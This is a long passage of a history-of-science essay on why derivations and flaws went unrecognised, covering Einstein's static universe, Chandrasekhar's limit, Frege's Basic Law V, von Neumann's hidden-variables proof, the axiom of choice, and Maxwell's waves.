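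Lemaître got the same response in 1927. He had derived the equations independently and connected them with the redshifts of distant nebulae, whose light is stretched as if they were moving away. Nussbaumer (2013), in *Einstein's conversion from his static to an expanding universe*, retells Lemaître's account of his meeting with Einstein in Brussels that autumn. After a few favourable technical remarks, Einstein said the idea looked "abominable" from a physical point of view. Lemaître tried to explain the redshifts to him in a taxi and came away thinking Einstein knew little about the astronomy.

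Lemaître's universe starts at Einstein's static radius and drifts away from it. Friedmann had listed the same solution in 1922 as a limiting case. The instability of Einstein's universe was thus implicit in print for eight years, but neither man pointed it out. Early in 1930, Eddington and a colleague were investigating whether Einstein's universe was stable when Lemaître sent Eddington the 1927 paper, apparently for the second time. Eddington wrote that it was "at once apparent from his formulae that the Einstein world is unstable", and published a proof in May.

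That proof covers changes that are the same everywhere. According to *On the Stability of the Einstein Static Universe*, Edward Harrison did not show until 1967 that uneven disturbances merely oscillate if radiation fills the model. *Some Generalities About Generality* (2015) puts the threshold for this behavior at a pressure of one fifth of the energy density.

Einstein stayed with Eddington in June 1930 and gave up the static universe in a paper of April 1931. He wrote that the static solution was unstable and that "on these grounds alone", apart from Edwin Hubble's observations, he no longer believed in it. Hubble, an American astronomer, had shown in 1929 that more distant nebulae have larger redshifts. Nussbaumer concludes that the instability changed Einstein's mind and that Hubble's data were secondary. Einstein's paper does say this, but he had known Friedmann's equations since 1922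 and did not use them to reject the static universe until the redshifts had made it doubtful. In February 1931 he told an audience in California that the redshifts had smashed his old construction "like a hammer blow".

Even then, Einstein tried to save part of the old idea. In *Einstein's aborted attempt at a dynamic steady-state universe* (2014), Nussbaumer describes a draft, which he dates to January 1931, in which Einstein proposed a universe that expands but always looks the same because new matter appears out of empty space. Einstein dropped the proposal after finding a numerical error.

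The 1931 paper also set Λ to zero, since Einstein had introduced it only to keep the universe static. Richard Tolman, a physicist in Pasadena, objected that choosing zero without a measurement was arbitrary. In 1998 and 1999 two teams of astronomers reported that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and *The cosmological constant problem* (2025) states that Λ makes up 72% of the universe's energy in their results.

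### Stars that cannot come to rest

Most astronomers of the 1920s believed that every star ends quietly as a white dwarf, a ball with about the Sun's mass but not much bigger than the Earth. A white dwarf has no fuel left. Its electrons hold it up, because quantum mechanics makes them move faster when they are squeezed into less space.

Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, a young Indian physicist at Cambridge, worked out what happens when the electrons approach the speed of light. To support a mass M at radius R, the pressure must be roughly GM²/R⁴. Slow electrons give a pressure proportional to ρ^(5/3), which is M^(5/3)/R⁵. As the star shrinks, this rises faster than the required pressure, so the star settles at some radius. For electrons near the speed of light, the pressure is proportional only to ρ^(4/3), which is M^(4/3)/R⁴. Both pressures then rise at the same rate as the star shrinks, so whether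 it can support itself depends only on its mass. Above a certain mass, the electron pressure is too low at every radius. Chandrasekhar's 1931 paper put this limit at 0.91 solar masses, and a better figure for the star's composition gives about 1.4.

In January 1935 Eddington attacked this result at a meeting of the Royal Astronomical Society. He said it implied that a heavier star would go on contracting until it was a few kilometres across and its gravity could hold in its light. That is a fair description of a black hole, but Eddington considered it a reductio ad absurdum. He thought there should be "a law of Nature" to stop a star from "behaving in this absurd way".

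Eddington looked for a fault in the ρ^(4/3) formula because he disliked where it led. He published an argument that the formula combined relativity and quantum theory wrongly and that ρ^(5/3) holds at every density, which would let a star of any mass reach a stable state. The argument was wrong, and the physicist Rudolf Peierls published a rebuttal in 1936. Still, *2020 Nobel Prize for Physics* (Samuel, 2020) is too harsh in saying that Eddington had only a conviction and no scientific argument. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had done something similar in 1932. He found the mass limit independently, noted that heavier stars exist without collapsing, and inferred that quantum mechanics must fail inside them.

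Einstein's turn came in 1939. He still took the Schwarzschild radius r_s for a real singularity, although only the coordinates fail there, and he wanted to show that matter can never get inside it. He imagined a cluster of particles that all circle a common centre under their joint gravity. A particle on a circular orbit of radius r around a mass has a speed v given by

v²/c² = r_s / (2(r − r_s))

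At r = 1.5 r_s, a particle in a circular orbit would have to move at the speed of light, and no circular orbit is possible closer in. Einstein concluded that "Schwarzschild singularities" do not exist in physical reality.

The calculation is correct, but it shows only that no cluster that small can stay in equilibrium. Einstein took it to mean that no cluster ever becomes that small, which follows only if clusters always stay in equilibrium. In Scientific American's *What Einstein Got Wrong*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss says Einstein believed that angular momentum would keep the particles of a collapsing object in stable orbits. As in 1917, he had assumed an unchanging system, so he had no equation for how it would change.

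Robert Oppenheimer and his student Hartland Snyder solved that equation in the same year. They calculated how a uniform ball of pressureless dust collapses under its own gravity. Its interior is one of Friedmann's universes in its contracting phase. By a clock moving with the dust, an ordinary star would collapse completely in about a day, while a distant observer would see it slow down and fade as it neared r_s. They wrote that the star tends to "close itself off from any communication with a distant observer".

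Few physicists took this up before the 1960s, and conviction was only part of the reason. The Second World War began on the day the paper appeared, and Oppenheimer went on to run the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Samuel explains that there were also good grounds for doubt, since real stars have pressure and are not perfect spheres, and matter falling unevenly might miss the centre and fly out again. Roger Penrose answered that doubt in 1965 with a proof that does not require symmetry.

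### A theorem that Skolem nearly had

A belief about which methods are respectable can also block a derivation. Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that the standard rules of logic are complete, meaning that every statement true under all interpretations of its symbols has a proof. Equivalently, if the rules cannot refute a statement, some interpretation makes it true.

The Norwegian mathematician Thoralf Skolem had almost all of the proof in 1922. Take a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that F(x,y)", where F contains no further "every" or "there is". Skolem's method builds a world for it out of whole numbers. The number 1 needs a partner, so let it be 2. Then 2 needs a partner, so let it be 3, and so on. Stage n of the construction requires

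F(1,2) and F(2,3) and … and F(n,n+1)

Each stage has only finitely many basic parts, so one can try every way of making them true or false. Skolem assumed that the statement was true in some world, possibly a very large one, which guarantees a solution at every stage. He then chose solutions that agree with one another through all the stages, and these make the statement true of the whole numbers.

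Gödel's proof needs only the weaker assumption that the rules cannot refute the statement. Suppose stage n has no solution, so no objects can be related as it requires. Using the rules, one can still derive from the original statement that there are objects x₁ to xₙ₊₁ related in that way, and this refutes the statement. So if there is no refutation, every stage has a solution, and the rest of Skolem's construction goes through. The missing step was this link between a failed stage and a formal refutation.

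In a letter to the logician Hao Wang in December 1967, Gödel called the theorem "an almost trivial consequence" of Skolem's paper and asked why nobody had drawn it. He blamed a blindness or prejudice among logicians, which he traced to their attitude to "non-finitary reasoning". Many of them, following Hilbert, held that reasoning about proofs should use only finite, checkable steps, which rules out choosing solutions that agree through infinitely many stages.

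Jacques Herbrand's 1930 thesis supports this diagnosis. Herbrand established the link between failed stages and refutations, but declined on principle to make the infinite choice. Skolem fits the diagnosis less well, since he had made an infinite choice himself in 1922. He also took little interest in formal rules of proof, and the question of whether the rules are complete became prominent only when Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed it in their 1928 textbook. Gödel answered it within about a year. Almost four decades later, he credited his success to philosophical views that he was keen to defend. The seven-year delay was probably due at least as much to the lack of a clear question as to prejudice.

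### Dirac's anti-electron

Paul Dirac also misread his own equation because of a prior belief, but physicists put the mistake right in about a year and a half. His equation of 1928 describes an electron in agreement with both quantum mechanics and relativity. In relativity the energy E of a particle with mass m and momentum p satisfies

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴

so E can be positive or negative. In older physics one could ignore the negative values, since energy changes smoothly and cannot cross the gap between +mc² and −mc². A quantum particle can jump across it, and every electron should then drop into a state of negative energy.

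At the start of 1930, Dirac published his solution. He proposed that electrons already fill all the negative-energy states, so no more can enter them, since no two electrons can share a state. An empty state would behave like a particle with positive energy and positive charge. Dirac identified these holes with protons. Physicists then knew of only two kinds of matter particle, the electron and the proton, and he later recalled that he had not dared to propose a third.

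Dirac's idea that the holes were protons soon met objections. A proton is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron, and Dirac could only hope that the forces between the electrons would explain the difference. Oppenheimer pointed out within weeks that an electron could fall into a hole and both would vanish as radiation. If the holes were protons, a hydrogen atom would survive for less than a billionth of a second. Weyl, who had himself suggested a link with protons in 1929, showed that the equations are symmetric between positive and negative charge, so a hole must have the mass of an electron. In May 1931 Dirac abandoned the proton interpretation and predicted "a new kind of particle, unknown to experimental physics", which he named the anti-electron. Carl Anderson, who was studying cosmic rays and not looking for Dirac's particle, photographed the track of one in August 1932.

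This delay was short for several reasons. Dirac's reading implied that hydrogen is unstable, which anyone could see was false. Einstein's static universe had a comparable consequence, given his estimate of the radius, but nobody worked it out. Physicists were also using Dirac's equation daily and competing to understand it, whereas only Einstein replied to Friedmann's paper. Finally, existing instruments could detect the new particle, while no telescope of 1939 could have found a collapsed star.

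Luck also played a part. Oppenheimer had the strongest objection to identifying the holes with protons, but he proposed that there are no holes at all, so he did not predict the anti-electron.

### Why such convictions are often worth having

Scientists could not work without beliefs of this kind, because most surprising derivations contain a mistake, and checking each one with an open mind would take nearly all their time. Peres and Ghirardi were both sure that Herbert's faster-than-light telegraph was impossible before either could say why, and they were right. In 1930 some physicists were ready to abandon the conservation of energy because energy seemed to disappear in a type of radioactive decay. Wolfgang Pauli kept the principle and proposed that an unseen particle carried the energy away, and experimenters detected it in 1956.

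The static universe was also a sensible belief. O'Raifeartaigh and colleagues report that historians generally consider it entirely reasonable for 1917, when most astronomers thought the universe was not much larger than the Milky Way, whose stars move slowly. Krauss argues in Scientific American that Einstein could have predicted the expansion if he had trusted his original equations. O'Raifeartaigh and colleagues find such criticism anachronistic, since Einstein wanted to know whether his theory could describe the universe astronomers knew. Friedmann called his expanding universes curiosities that no reliable data could yet support.

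In 1917 Einstein wrote to de Sitter, about whether Λ is zero, that conviction "is a good mainspring, but a bad judge". It is hard to say how often prior convictions mislead, because historians write about the famous failures and seldom about the wrong papers that someone rightly ignored. Einstein's conviction that the universe was static excuses him for not exploring expanding universes that year, which would have taken a great deal of work with no data to guide it. But it does not excuse him for leaving the stability of his own model unchecked, because a few lines of algebra would have shown that his static universe could not last.

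## Proofs and axioms accepted with a hidden flaw

Einstein knew he was assuming a static universe, but other assumptions have gone unexamined because they looked like plain logic or were premises of famous proofs that few people reread.

### Frege's Basic Law V

Gottlob Frege, a mathematician at the University of Jena, wanted to show that arithmetic is part of logic. In *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic), whose first volume appeared in 1893, he derived the properties of the whole numbers from a few axioms. He wrote out every step in symbols so that no assumption would go unstated, but one of the axioms he stated was flawed.

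That axiom, Basic Law V, gives two concepts the same extension exactly when they apply to the same things. A concept's extension is roughly the collection of things it applies to, so "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" share an extension. Frege also treated extensions as objects, so a concept can apply to an extension, even its own. The concept "is an extension" applies to its own extension, while "is a planet" does not.

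The British philosopher Bertrand Russell found in about 1901 that this leads to a contradiction:

1. Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that does not apply to it", and let r be the extension of R.
2. Suppose R applies to r. Then r is the extension of some concept F that does not apply to r. F and R have the same extension, so by Basic Law V they apply to the same things. Since F does not apply to r, neither does R, which contradicts the supposition.
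3. So R does not apply to r. But then r is the extension of a concept that does not apply to it, namely R itself. That is exactly the condition for R to apply to r, so R does apply to r after all.

Basic Law V fails because it requires more objects than there are. Three objects allow eight concepts that differ in what they apply to, and n objects allow 2ⁿ. The law gives each of these concepts its own extension, and extensions are themselves objects. There would therefore have to be at least 2ⁿ objects, but 2ⁿ is always larger than n. Georg Cantor had published a proof in 1891 that the same holds for infinite collections, so the contradiction could have been derived as soon as Frege's book appeared. Russell found the paradox while working through Cantor's argument.

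Russell wrote to Frege about the paradox on 16 June 1902, while the second volume of Frege's *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* was in press. Frege replied within a week, with what Deutsch, Marshall and Irvine (2024) describe as dismay and admiration. In an afterword to the volume, he admitted he had always recognized that Basic Law V was less evident than his other axioms. In the 1893 foreword, he had said that any dispute over his system would be about this law, but he had also predicted that nobody would show that his principles led to false conclusions. For nine years nobody followed up the doubt, mostly because the book had very few readers. Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician at Göttingen, had found the paradox independently but did not publish it.

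The afterword also proposed a repair. Frege let two concepts share an extension if they apply to the same things, with the possible exception of that extension itself. But then each object can be the extension of at most two concepts, one that applies to it and one that does not. So n objects can be the extensions of at most 2n concepts, which is too few when n is three or more. The Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski showed in 1938 that the amended law yields a contradiction if there are at least two objects, and arithmetic needs infinitely many.

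Much of Frege's work was still sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic*, he made essential use of Basic Law V only to derive what is now called Hume's Principle, which holds that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired off with none left over. His derivation of arithmetic from that principle doesn't need the faulty axiom. Few philosophers noticed this until Crispin Wright rediscovered it in the early 1980s, some eighty years after Russell's letter. They had stopped examining the *Grundgesetze* because they knew it was inconsistent.

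Basic Law V may not be the only source of the contradiction. Russell's derivation also depends on the principle that every condition one can write down, including the one for R, defines a concept. Hamkins (2023) proved in *Fregean abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory* that a version of the law restricted to classes that a formula can define holds in standard set theory. In that setting, Russell's argument shows only that no formula can define R.

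### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Frege accepted Russell's letter at once because anyone could check the contradiction it described. John von Neumann's error, if he made one, was harder to recognise because his theorem follows from its assumptions.

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. A hidden-variable theory adds further quantities that determine every result. The probabilities then reflect only ignorance of those quantities, as the pressure of a gas reflects the average effect of molecules nobody can track. Von Neumann's 1932 book contained a proof that physicists believed ruled out all such theories.

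Von Neumann's proof concerns *expectation values*, the averages of a quantity over many systems prepared in the same way. Quantum mechanics represents each measurable quantity by an operator, and one can add two operators even if no experiment can measure the two quantities together. Von Neumann assumed that their expectation values also add. This is true of every quantum state, but he also required it of the hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result. From this and three other assumptions he derived a general formula for expectation values, and no state that fits the formula gives every quantity a definite value.

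An electron's spin shows how the assumption works. In suitable units, a measurement of spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. The operator for the diagonal between x and y is the sum of the operators for x and y, divided by √2. If hidden variables fix a result, its average over identical electrons is simply that result, so the results themselves would have to satisfy

±1 = (±1 ± 1)/√2

The right-hand side can only be −√2, 0 or √2, so no hidden-variable theory can meet von Neumann's requirement. The physicist John Bell gave nearly the same example, with spins of ±1/2, in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave* (1982) and concluded that the requirement was absurd.

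Bell gave his reasons in an earlier paper, *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (Bell 1966). Measuring spin along x, along y and along the diagonal requires three magnet orientations, and therefore three separate experiments. Their results don't have to be additive in each individual case. A hidden-variable theory has to reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics only after averaging over the hidden variables.

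Bell proved the point with a model. Each electron carries a number λ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −½ and ½. If the electron starts with its spin along x, a measurement at an angle θ of up to 90° from x gives +1 when λ is at least −½ cos θ, and −1 otherwise. For x, y and the diagonal between them, this gives:

| Share of electrons | x | y | Diagonal | (x + y)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
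| 50% | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.41 |
| 35.4% | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 14.6% | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The last two columns differ for every electron, but their averages are equal and match quantum mechanics exactly. Bell only wanted an example of hidden variables doing what the theorem supposedly forbids, and he attached no physical meaning to λ.

### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, had published the same objection in 1935. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with the additivity assumption. Additivity holds for a group of systems that share a quantum state, but it need not hold within subgroups sorted by some further feature. Assuming that it does means assuming that no further feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann had set out to prove.

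Hermann sent an earlier version of her critique to several leading physicists in 1933, according to Dieks (2018) in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, answering for Niels Bohr, conceded at once that the mathematics alone could not exclude a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics, though he thought physical arguments made one very unlikely. The record is more mixed than Mermin (1993) suggests in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, where he writes that physicists seem to have ignored her entirely, while many generations of graduate students heard that von Neumann had settled the matter.

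Some of the best-informed people knew the limits of the proof within two years, but the knowledge did not spread. Dieks gives ordinary reasons. Hermann's essay appeared in a philosophical series that few physicists read, and her four-page summary in a well-known science journal left out von Neumann. She had also come to believe that hidden variables were unnecessary, so she gave nobody a reason to look for them.

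Bell's experience shows how the stronger version spread. As a student he could not read German, and no English translation of von Neumann's book appeared until 1955. He learned of the theorem from a 1949 book by Max Born, who wrote that "no concealed parameters can be introduced" to make the theory deterministic. Born added that a deterministic theory might still be possible if it differed essentially from the present one. Bell nevertheless put the question aside and "got on with more practical things".

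In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory in which a particle always has a definite position and the wave function guides its motion. The theory reproduces all the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics for particles much slower than light. It avoids von Neumann's theorem because most measurements do not reveal a value the particle already had. For example, a particle in a closed box can be at rest, but measuring its momentum will still give a nonzero value because the measurement changes the wave that guides it.

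Louis de Broglie had proposed a similar theory in 1927 and given it up. He returned to it after Bohm's papers and admitted that he had overrated the theorem. According to Bell, others were still publishing new impossibility proofs in 1978. Bell wrote his criticism in 1964, but according to Mermin the manuscript lay in a drawer at the journal's offices for over a year.

The same paper examines a stronger proof, based on a theorem by the mathematician Andrew Gleason, which makes the seemingly harmless demand that additivity hold only for quantities that can be measured together. The proof also assumes, without stating it, that the result for one quantity does not depend on which others are measured with it, and Bohm's theory violates this assumption. Bell located the danger "not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions".

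The belief that hidden variables were impossible also discouraged physicists from asking what they would have to be like. Bell noticed that in Bohm's theory a measurement in one place can instantly affect a distant particle, and he wondered whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature. Bell's theorem shows that no such theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics if each result depends only on local conditions.

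In 1982, Bell advised physicists to "always test your general reasoning against simple models". Small examples have also exposed faults in other fields, including in a published convergence proof for Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which computers use to prove their identities to each other.

### Whether von Neumann or his readers made the mistake

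In *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, Bub (2010) argues that Bell misread von Neumann's additivity assumption, and that it is really a definition. Von Neumann had warned that measurements of two incompatible quantities cannot be combined into a measurement of their sum. His example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which has one part that depends on momentum and another that depends on position. Physicists work out this energy from the frequency of the light the atom emits, not by measuring the two parts and adding them.

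On Bub's reading, von Neumann therefore defined the sum of two such quantities as the quantity whose average always equals the sum of their averages. Additivity is then true by definition, and a hidden-variable theory must instead give up the rule that the sum of the two operators represents this quantity, as Bohm's theory does.

Dieks agrees, and points to passages in which von Neumann was careful. Von Neumann wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say causality was finished, and that quantum mechanics might even be false, though he thought this improbable. Bohm later reported hearing that von Neumann accepted Bohm's theory as consistent.

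Mermin and Schack (2018) reply in *Homer nodded* that von Neumann's assumptions contain another definition of the sum of two quantities, as the quantity represented by the sum of their operators. The additivity of averages is then a separate claim, and it can fail for the hidden states without changing anything in ordinary quantum mechanics. When von Neumann considered which assumptions a hidden-variable theory would have to abandon, he named only those about operators. Mermin and Schack think he overlooked the possibility of abandoning the additivity of averages instead.

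The two sides agree about the mathematics. In Bell's table, one can say either that the diagonal operator does not represent the sum of the x and y values, or that it does and the single results fail to add. They dispute who was at fault. If Bub and Dieks are right, von Neumann proved a limited result and said so. The mistake was then made by the readers who dropped his conditions, and later by Bell, who attacked a claim von Neumann had not made. If Mermin and Schack are right, von Neumann missed a gap in his own argument, and most of his readers trusted him instead of checking.

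Von Neumann's own summary supports Mermin and Schack's view. He wrote that the established results of quantum mechanics "can never be re-derived" with hidden parameters, but Bohm later re-derived them this way. *Hidden Variables* (2024) defends von Neumann's analysis as an investigation rather than a proof, but accepts that Bohm's theory may be a counterexample to one of his main conclusions, that hidden variables would produce observable deviations from quantum mechanics. Still, Dieks has shown that the popular story that the whole profession accepted the proof uncritically is too simple.

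Other writers now use the episode as a precedent. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) compares it with the common view that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and argues that this view also depends on a hidden assumption. The comparison is not evidence for that claim, since most long-accepted theorems have no such gap.

### The axiom of choice

Unlike von Neumann, who wrote his assumption down, many mathematicians in the late nineteenth century used the axiom of choice without stating it. Several of them objected to the axiom when they saw it in print.

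Under the axiom of choice, any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set, even if nobody can give a rule for picking. Russell illustrated this with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. One can take the left shoe from every pair, but the socks in a pair are alike, so no rule picks one sock from each pair.

Zermelo stated the axiom of choice in September 1904 to prove that every set can be well-ordered, meaning that its members can be arranged so that every non-empty subset has a first member. The Hungarian mathematician Julius König had just presented a proof that the real numbers have no such ordering. *Set Theory Jottings 5. Zermelo to the Rescue! (Part 1)* (2025) repeats an account that Zermelo found König's error within a day. Cantor and others had a motive to check König's claim because it contradicted what they expected, whereas von Neumann's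 theorem agreed with what most physicists already believed.

The French mathematicians Émile Borel, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue rejected Zermelo's axiom in letters published in 1905, while Jacques Hadamard defended it. According to Scientific American, Zermelo then showed that some of his fiercest critics had used the axiom in their own work without realising it.

Suppose there are infinitely many sets A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and the members of each can be listed in a sequence. To merge them into a single list, take the first member of A₁, then the second of A₁ and the first of A₂, and continue along the diagonals. This argument uses a form of the axiom of choice, which is easy to miss. Each set has many possible listings, and the proof has to pick one for every set without a rule for doing so.

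Lebesgue's 1902 theory of length and area depends on similar choices. To show that the lengths of infinitely many separate sets add up to the length of their union, one covers each set with intervals whose total length is only slightly too large, which requires choosing a cover for every set. In 1963 Solomon Feferman and Azriel Levy showed that without the axiom of choice, one cannot rule out that the real line is a union of listable sets A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Each of those sets has length zero, so if lengths added up as Lebesgue said, the line would have length zero too.

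The critics had a partial defence, because their proofs needed only a sequence of choices, one after another, while Zermelo's needed a choice from every non-empty subset of a set at once. One can consistently accept the weaker principle without the stronger one. But the critics made this distinction only after Zermelo had stated the axiom. Giuseppe Peano had noticed the problem in 1890, when he refused to make infinitely many arbitrary choices in a proof, but few mathematicians pursued it.

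According to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians remained hesitant about the axiom of choice because it provides sets without a way to construct them, and Zermelo at first left it out of his revised list of axioms in 1930. In 1938 Gödel proved that if the other axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent when the axiom is added. Borel and Lebesgue had therefore unknowingly used an assumption that, unlike Frege's law, introduces no contradiction of its own.

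## What ended the delays

Different kinds of delay need different remedies. One letter from Russell convinced Frege, and Robertson changed Einstein's mind about gravitational waves, but most of the long delays took more than a letter or a conversation to end. Some ended when a physicist rewrote the equations or did an experiment. Others ended when a thought experiment changed the argument or when scattered researchers began to work together. In 2026 computers found proofs and counterexamples that mathematicians had sought for decades.

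### Maxwell's equations and the waves they imply

James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1865 as 20 equations in 20 unknowns. He used them to show that electric and magnetic disturbances travel at the speed of light, and concluded that light is such a disturbance. The equations also imply that an alternating current sends out waves, but Maxwell did not draw that conclusion. According to *The Maxwellians*, a set of lecture notes on Bruce Hunt's 1991 book of the same name, he thought light arose mechanically, through some connection between matter and the ether, the medium that physicists then believed filled all space.

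In 1879 the Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald went further and argued that electrical circuits cannot produce waves at all. Maxwell had said that a disturbance confined to one region would spread outwards from it. FitzGerald objected that a potential, the quantity A from which Maxwell calculated the fields, cannot be zero in one region and non-zero in another. That is true of any potential that satisfies

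∇²A = 0

where ∇²A measures how A at a point differs from its average close by. But Maxwell's theory also contains the displacement current, an effect of changing electric fields that acts like a current even in empty space. With it the equation becomes

∇²A = (1/c²) ∂²A/∂t²

and this allows a pulse that is zero everywhere except in a thin, expanding shell. FitzGerald had applied a theorem from the older theory to the new one.

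He also argued from energy. Maxwell had described his theory as equivalent to those of German physicists who held that charges act on one another directly across empty space. In those theories, a closed system of conductors keeps all its energy, so a wave could not carry any away.

FitzGerald had the right equation in front of him, but the solution he considered was a standing wave, which oscillates in place. In about 1883 he read Lord Rayleigh's *Theory of Sound* (1877), which uses the same equation for sound and picks a different solution. For waves around a point, the two are

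- standing wave: sin(kr) cos(ωt) / r
- travelling wave: sin(kr − ωt) / r

where r is the distance from the point, and k and ω fix the wavelength and the frequency. Over a full cycle the standing wave moves as much energy inwards as outwards, while the travelling wave carries energy away. So a circuit can lose energy to the space around it without violating any conservation law.

FitzGerald then worked out how much it loses. He compared the current to a bubble in a big jelly. If the bubble swells and shrinks slowly, the jelly gives back all the energy it received, but if the bubble moves fast, some of the energy escapes as vibration. For a small loop of wire, he found that the energy at distance r is proportional to

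l² + 1/r², where l = 2π/wavelength

The 1/r² part returns to the wire each time the current reverses, and only the constant part leaves for good. The power radiated by a loop of radius a with peak current i is proportional to

(πa²i)² / (c³T⁴)

where T is the period of the oscillation. Halving the period multiplies the power by 16. By the modern version of the formula, a loop one metre in radius with a peak current of one ampere radiates about a fifth of a watt at ten million cycles per second, but only about 10⁻²² watts at the 50 cycles of a mains supply. FitzGerald remarked that the energy is very small "except for very rapid vibrations indeed", which explains why nobody had come across the waves by accident. He suggested a discharging capacitor as a fast enough source. To detect the waves, one could reflect them from a wall and look for the points where the incoming and reflected waves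 cancel.

Oliver Lodge, a physicist in England, had hoped since 1879 to produce light electrically but had not thought of looking for longer waves. In a letter to FitzGerald, he called himself "brutally ignorant of the ordinary undulatory theory" and said he had been hindered by a wrong idea of how electromagnetic effects spread.

In the mid-1880s Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught former telegraph operator, condensed Maxwell's long list into the four equations that physicists use today. In empty space, two of them are

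∇ × E = −μ ∂H/∂t

∇ × H = ε ∂E/∂t

where E is the electric field, H is the magnetic field, ε and μ are constants, and ∇× measures how strongly a field circulates around a point. Multiplying the second equation by E and the first by H, and subtracting, gives

∂/∂t (½εE² + ½μH²) = −∇·(E × H)

The bracket on the left is the energy stored in the fields, and E × H is the rate at which energy flows through each unit of area. In this notation, one can show in two lines that energy travels through the space around a wire and need not come back, which refutes FitzGerald's argument from energy. John Henry Poynting published the formula for the flow in 1884, and Heaviside found it independently.

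Heaviside's notation made the theory far easier for everyone else to use, but it did not end that delay, because FitzGerald had already corrected himself by then. He had needed a solution that somebody had worked out for the same equation in a different subject.

FitzGerald had used such a match before. In 1839 another Irishman, James MacCullagh, had derived the laws of reflection and refraction from an imagined ether that stores energy when its parts twist. Critics at Cambridge rejected this ether as physically impossible. From 1878 FitzGerald showed that MacCullagh's energy formulas become Maxwell's if the symbol for the ether's velocity stands for magnetic force and the symbol for its twist stands for electric displacement. All of MacCullagh's results on reflection and refraction therefore hold in Maxwell's theory, though he derived them a quarter of a century before Maxwell stated it.

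Heinrich Hertz, working independently in Karlsruhe, produced the waves with electric sparks in 1887 and 1888 and detected them by the tiny sparks they caused in a loop of wire. He measured the wavelength much as FitzGerald had proposed, by reflecting the waves from a metal sheet. The experiment won over physicists who still believed in direct action at a distance, but FitzGerald had already recognized that Maxwell's equations allow a circuit to radiate. Of the 23 years between Maxwell's paper and general acceptance, about 18 passed before anyone corrected the derivation, and only about five more passed before Hertz's results.

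### Beads on a rough rod

In the 1950s, no experiment could settle whether gravitational waves carry energy, which Rosen denied. The question was hard because general relativity has no formula, valid in all coordinates, for the energy of the gravitational field at a point. A person in free fall feels no gravity, so the field vanishes at their location in coordinates that fall with them. Rosen had calculated a quantity that depends on the choice of coordinates, and got zero.

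In 1956 Felix Pirani asked instead what an observer could measure. Cervantes-Cota, Galindo-Uribarri and Smoot (2016), in *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves*, explain that he avoided the problem of coordinates by showing that a passing wave moves particles back and forth. For two free particles a distance L apart, in a suitable direction across the path of a weak wave,

d²L/dt² = ½ L d²h/dt²

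where h is the strength of the wave, a pure number. Pirani's paper appeared in a Polish journal. He had gone to Poland to visit Infeld, who had lost his Canadian citizenship after moving back there. Most physicists did not know the paper.

At a conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in January 1957, Richard Feynman and Hermann Bondi used Pirani's equation to show that gravitational waves carry energy. Their argument involves two beads that can slide along a slightly rough rod lying across the path of the wave. If the beads were free, the distance between them would oscillate by up to ½hL either way, according to the equation. The rod hardly changes length, because the electrical forces between its atoms resist the stretching. The beads therefore slide to and fro along the rod, and friction warms it with energy that can only have come from the wave.

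This "sticky bead" argument adds hardly any mathematics to Pirani's. It works because the choice of coordinates does not affect whether the rod gets warmer. In one common choice, free beads appear not to move as the wave passes, but the rod moves beneath them and the friction is the same.

The argument covers only a wave that has already arrived, not its source. The dispute then moved to whether two stars orbiting each other emit waves, as described in *Relativistic Lighthouses* (Kennefick, 2018). Bondi himself doubted that they do. An accelerating electric charge radiates, but an orbiting star is in free fall, which general relativity counts as unaccelerated motion. Physicists were still arguing about this in 1962 at a conference in Warsaw, which Feynman told his wife in a letter was full of "dopes". When Peter Havas told a meeting in Paris in 1973 that the question was open, two of the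 recorded comments supported his view, two opposed it and two were neutral.

The following year Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar that circles another star in just under eight hours, and its orbit later turned out to shrink at the predicted rate. Kennefick thinks the pulsar at first made the controversy worse. Until then, the few people who cared about orbiting stars could disagree indefinitely, because nobody expected to see the effect. The discovery brought in more physicists with more at stake, and the argument over whether Einstein's 1918 formula applied to such strong gravity grew sharper. The sceptics stopped objecting only in the mid-1980s. On this account, the measurement helped end the dispute indirectly, by giving theorists a reason to finish calculations they had left unfinished for years.

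### How general relativity became a field

A conference like Chapel Hill could hardly have taken place twenty years earlier. The historian Jean Eisenstaedt called the years from about 1925 to 1955 the "low-water mark" of general relativity, when few people studied it and most physicists thought it had little to do with the real world. Historians usually call the revival that followed a renaissance, but they disagree about its cause.

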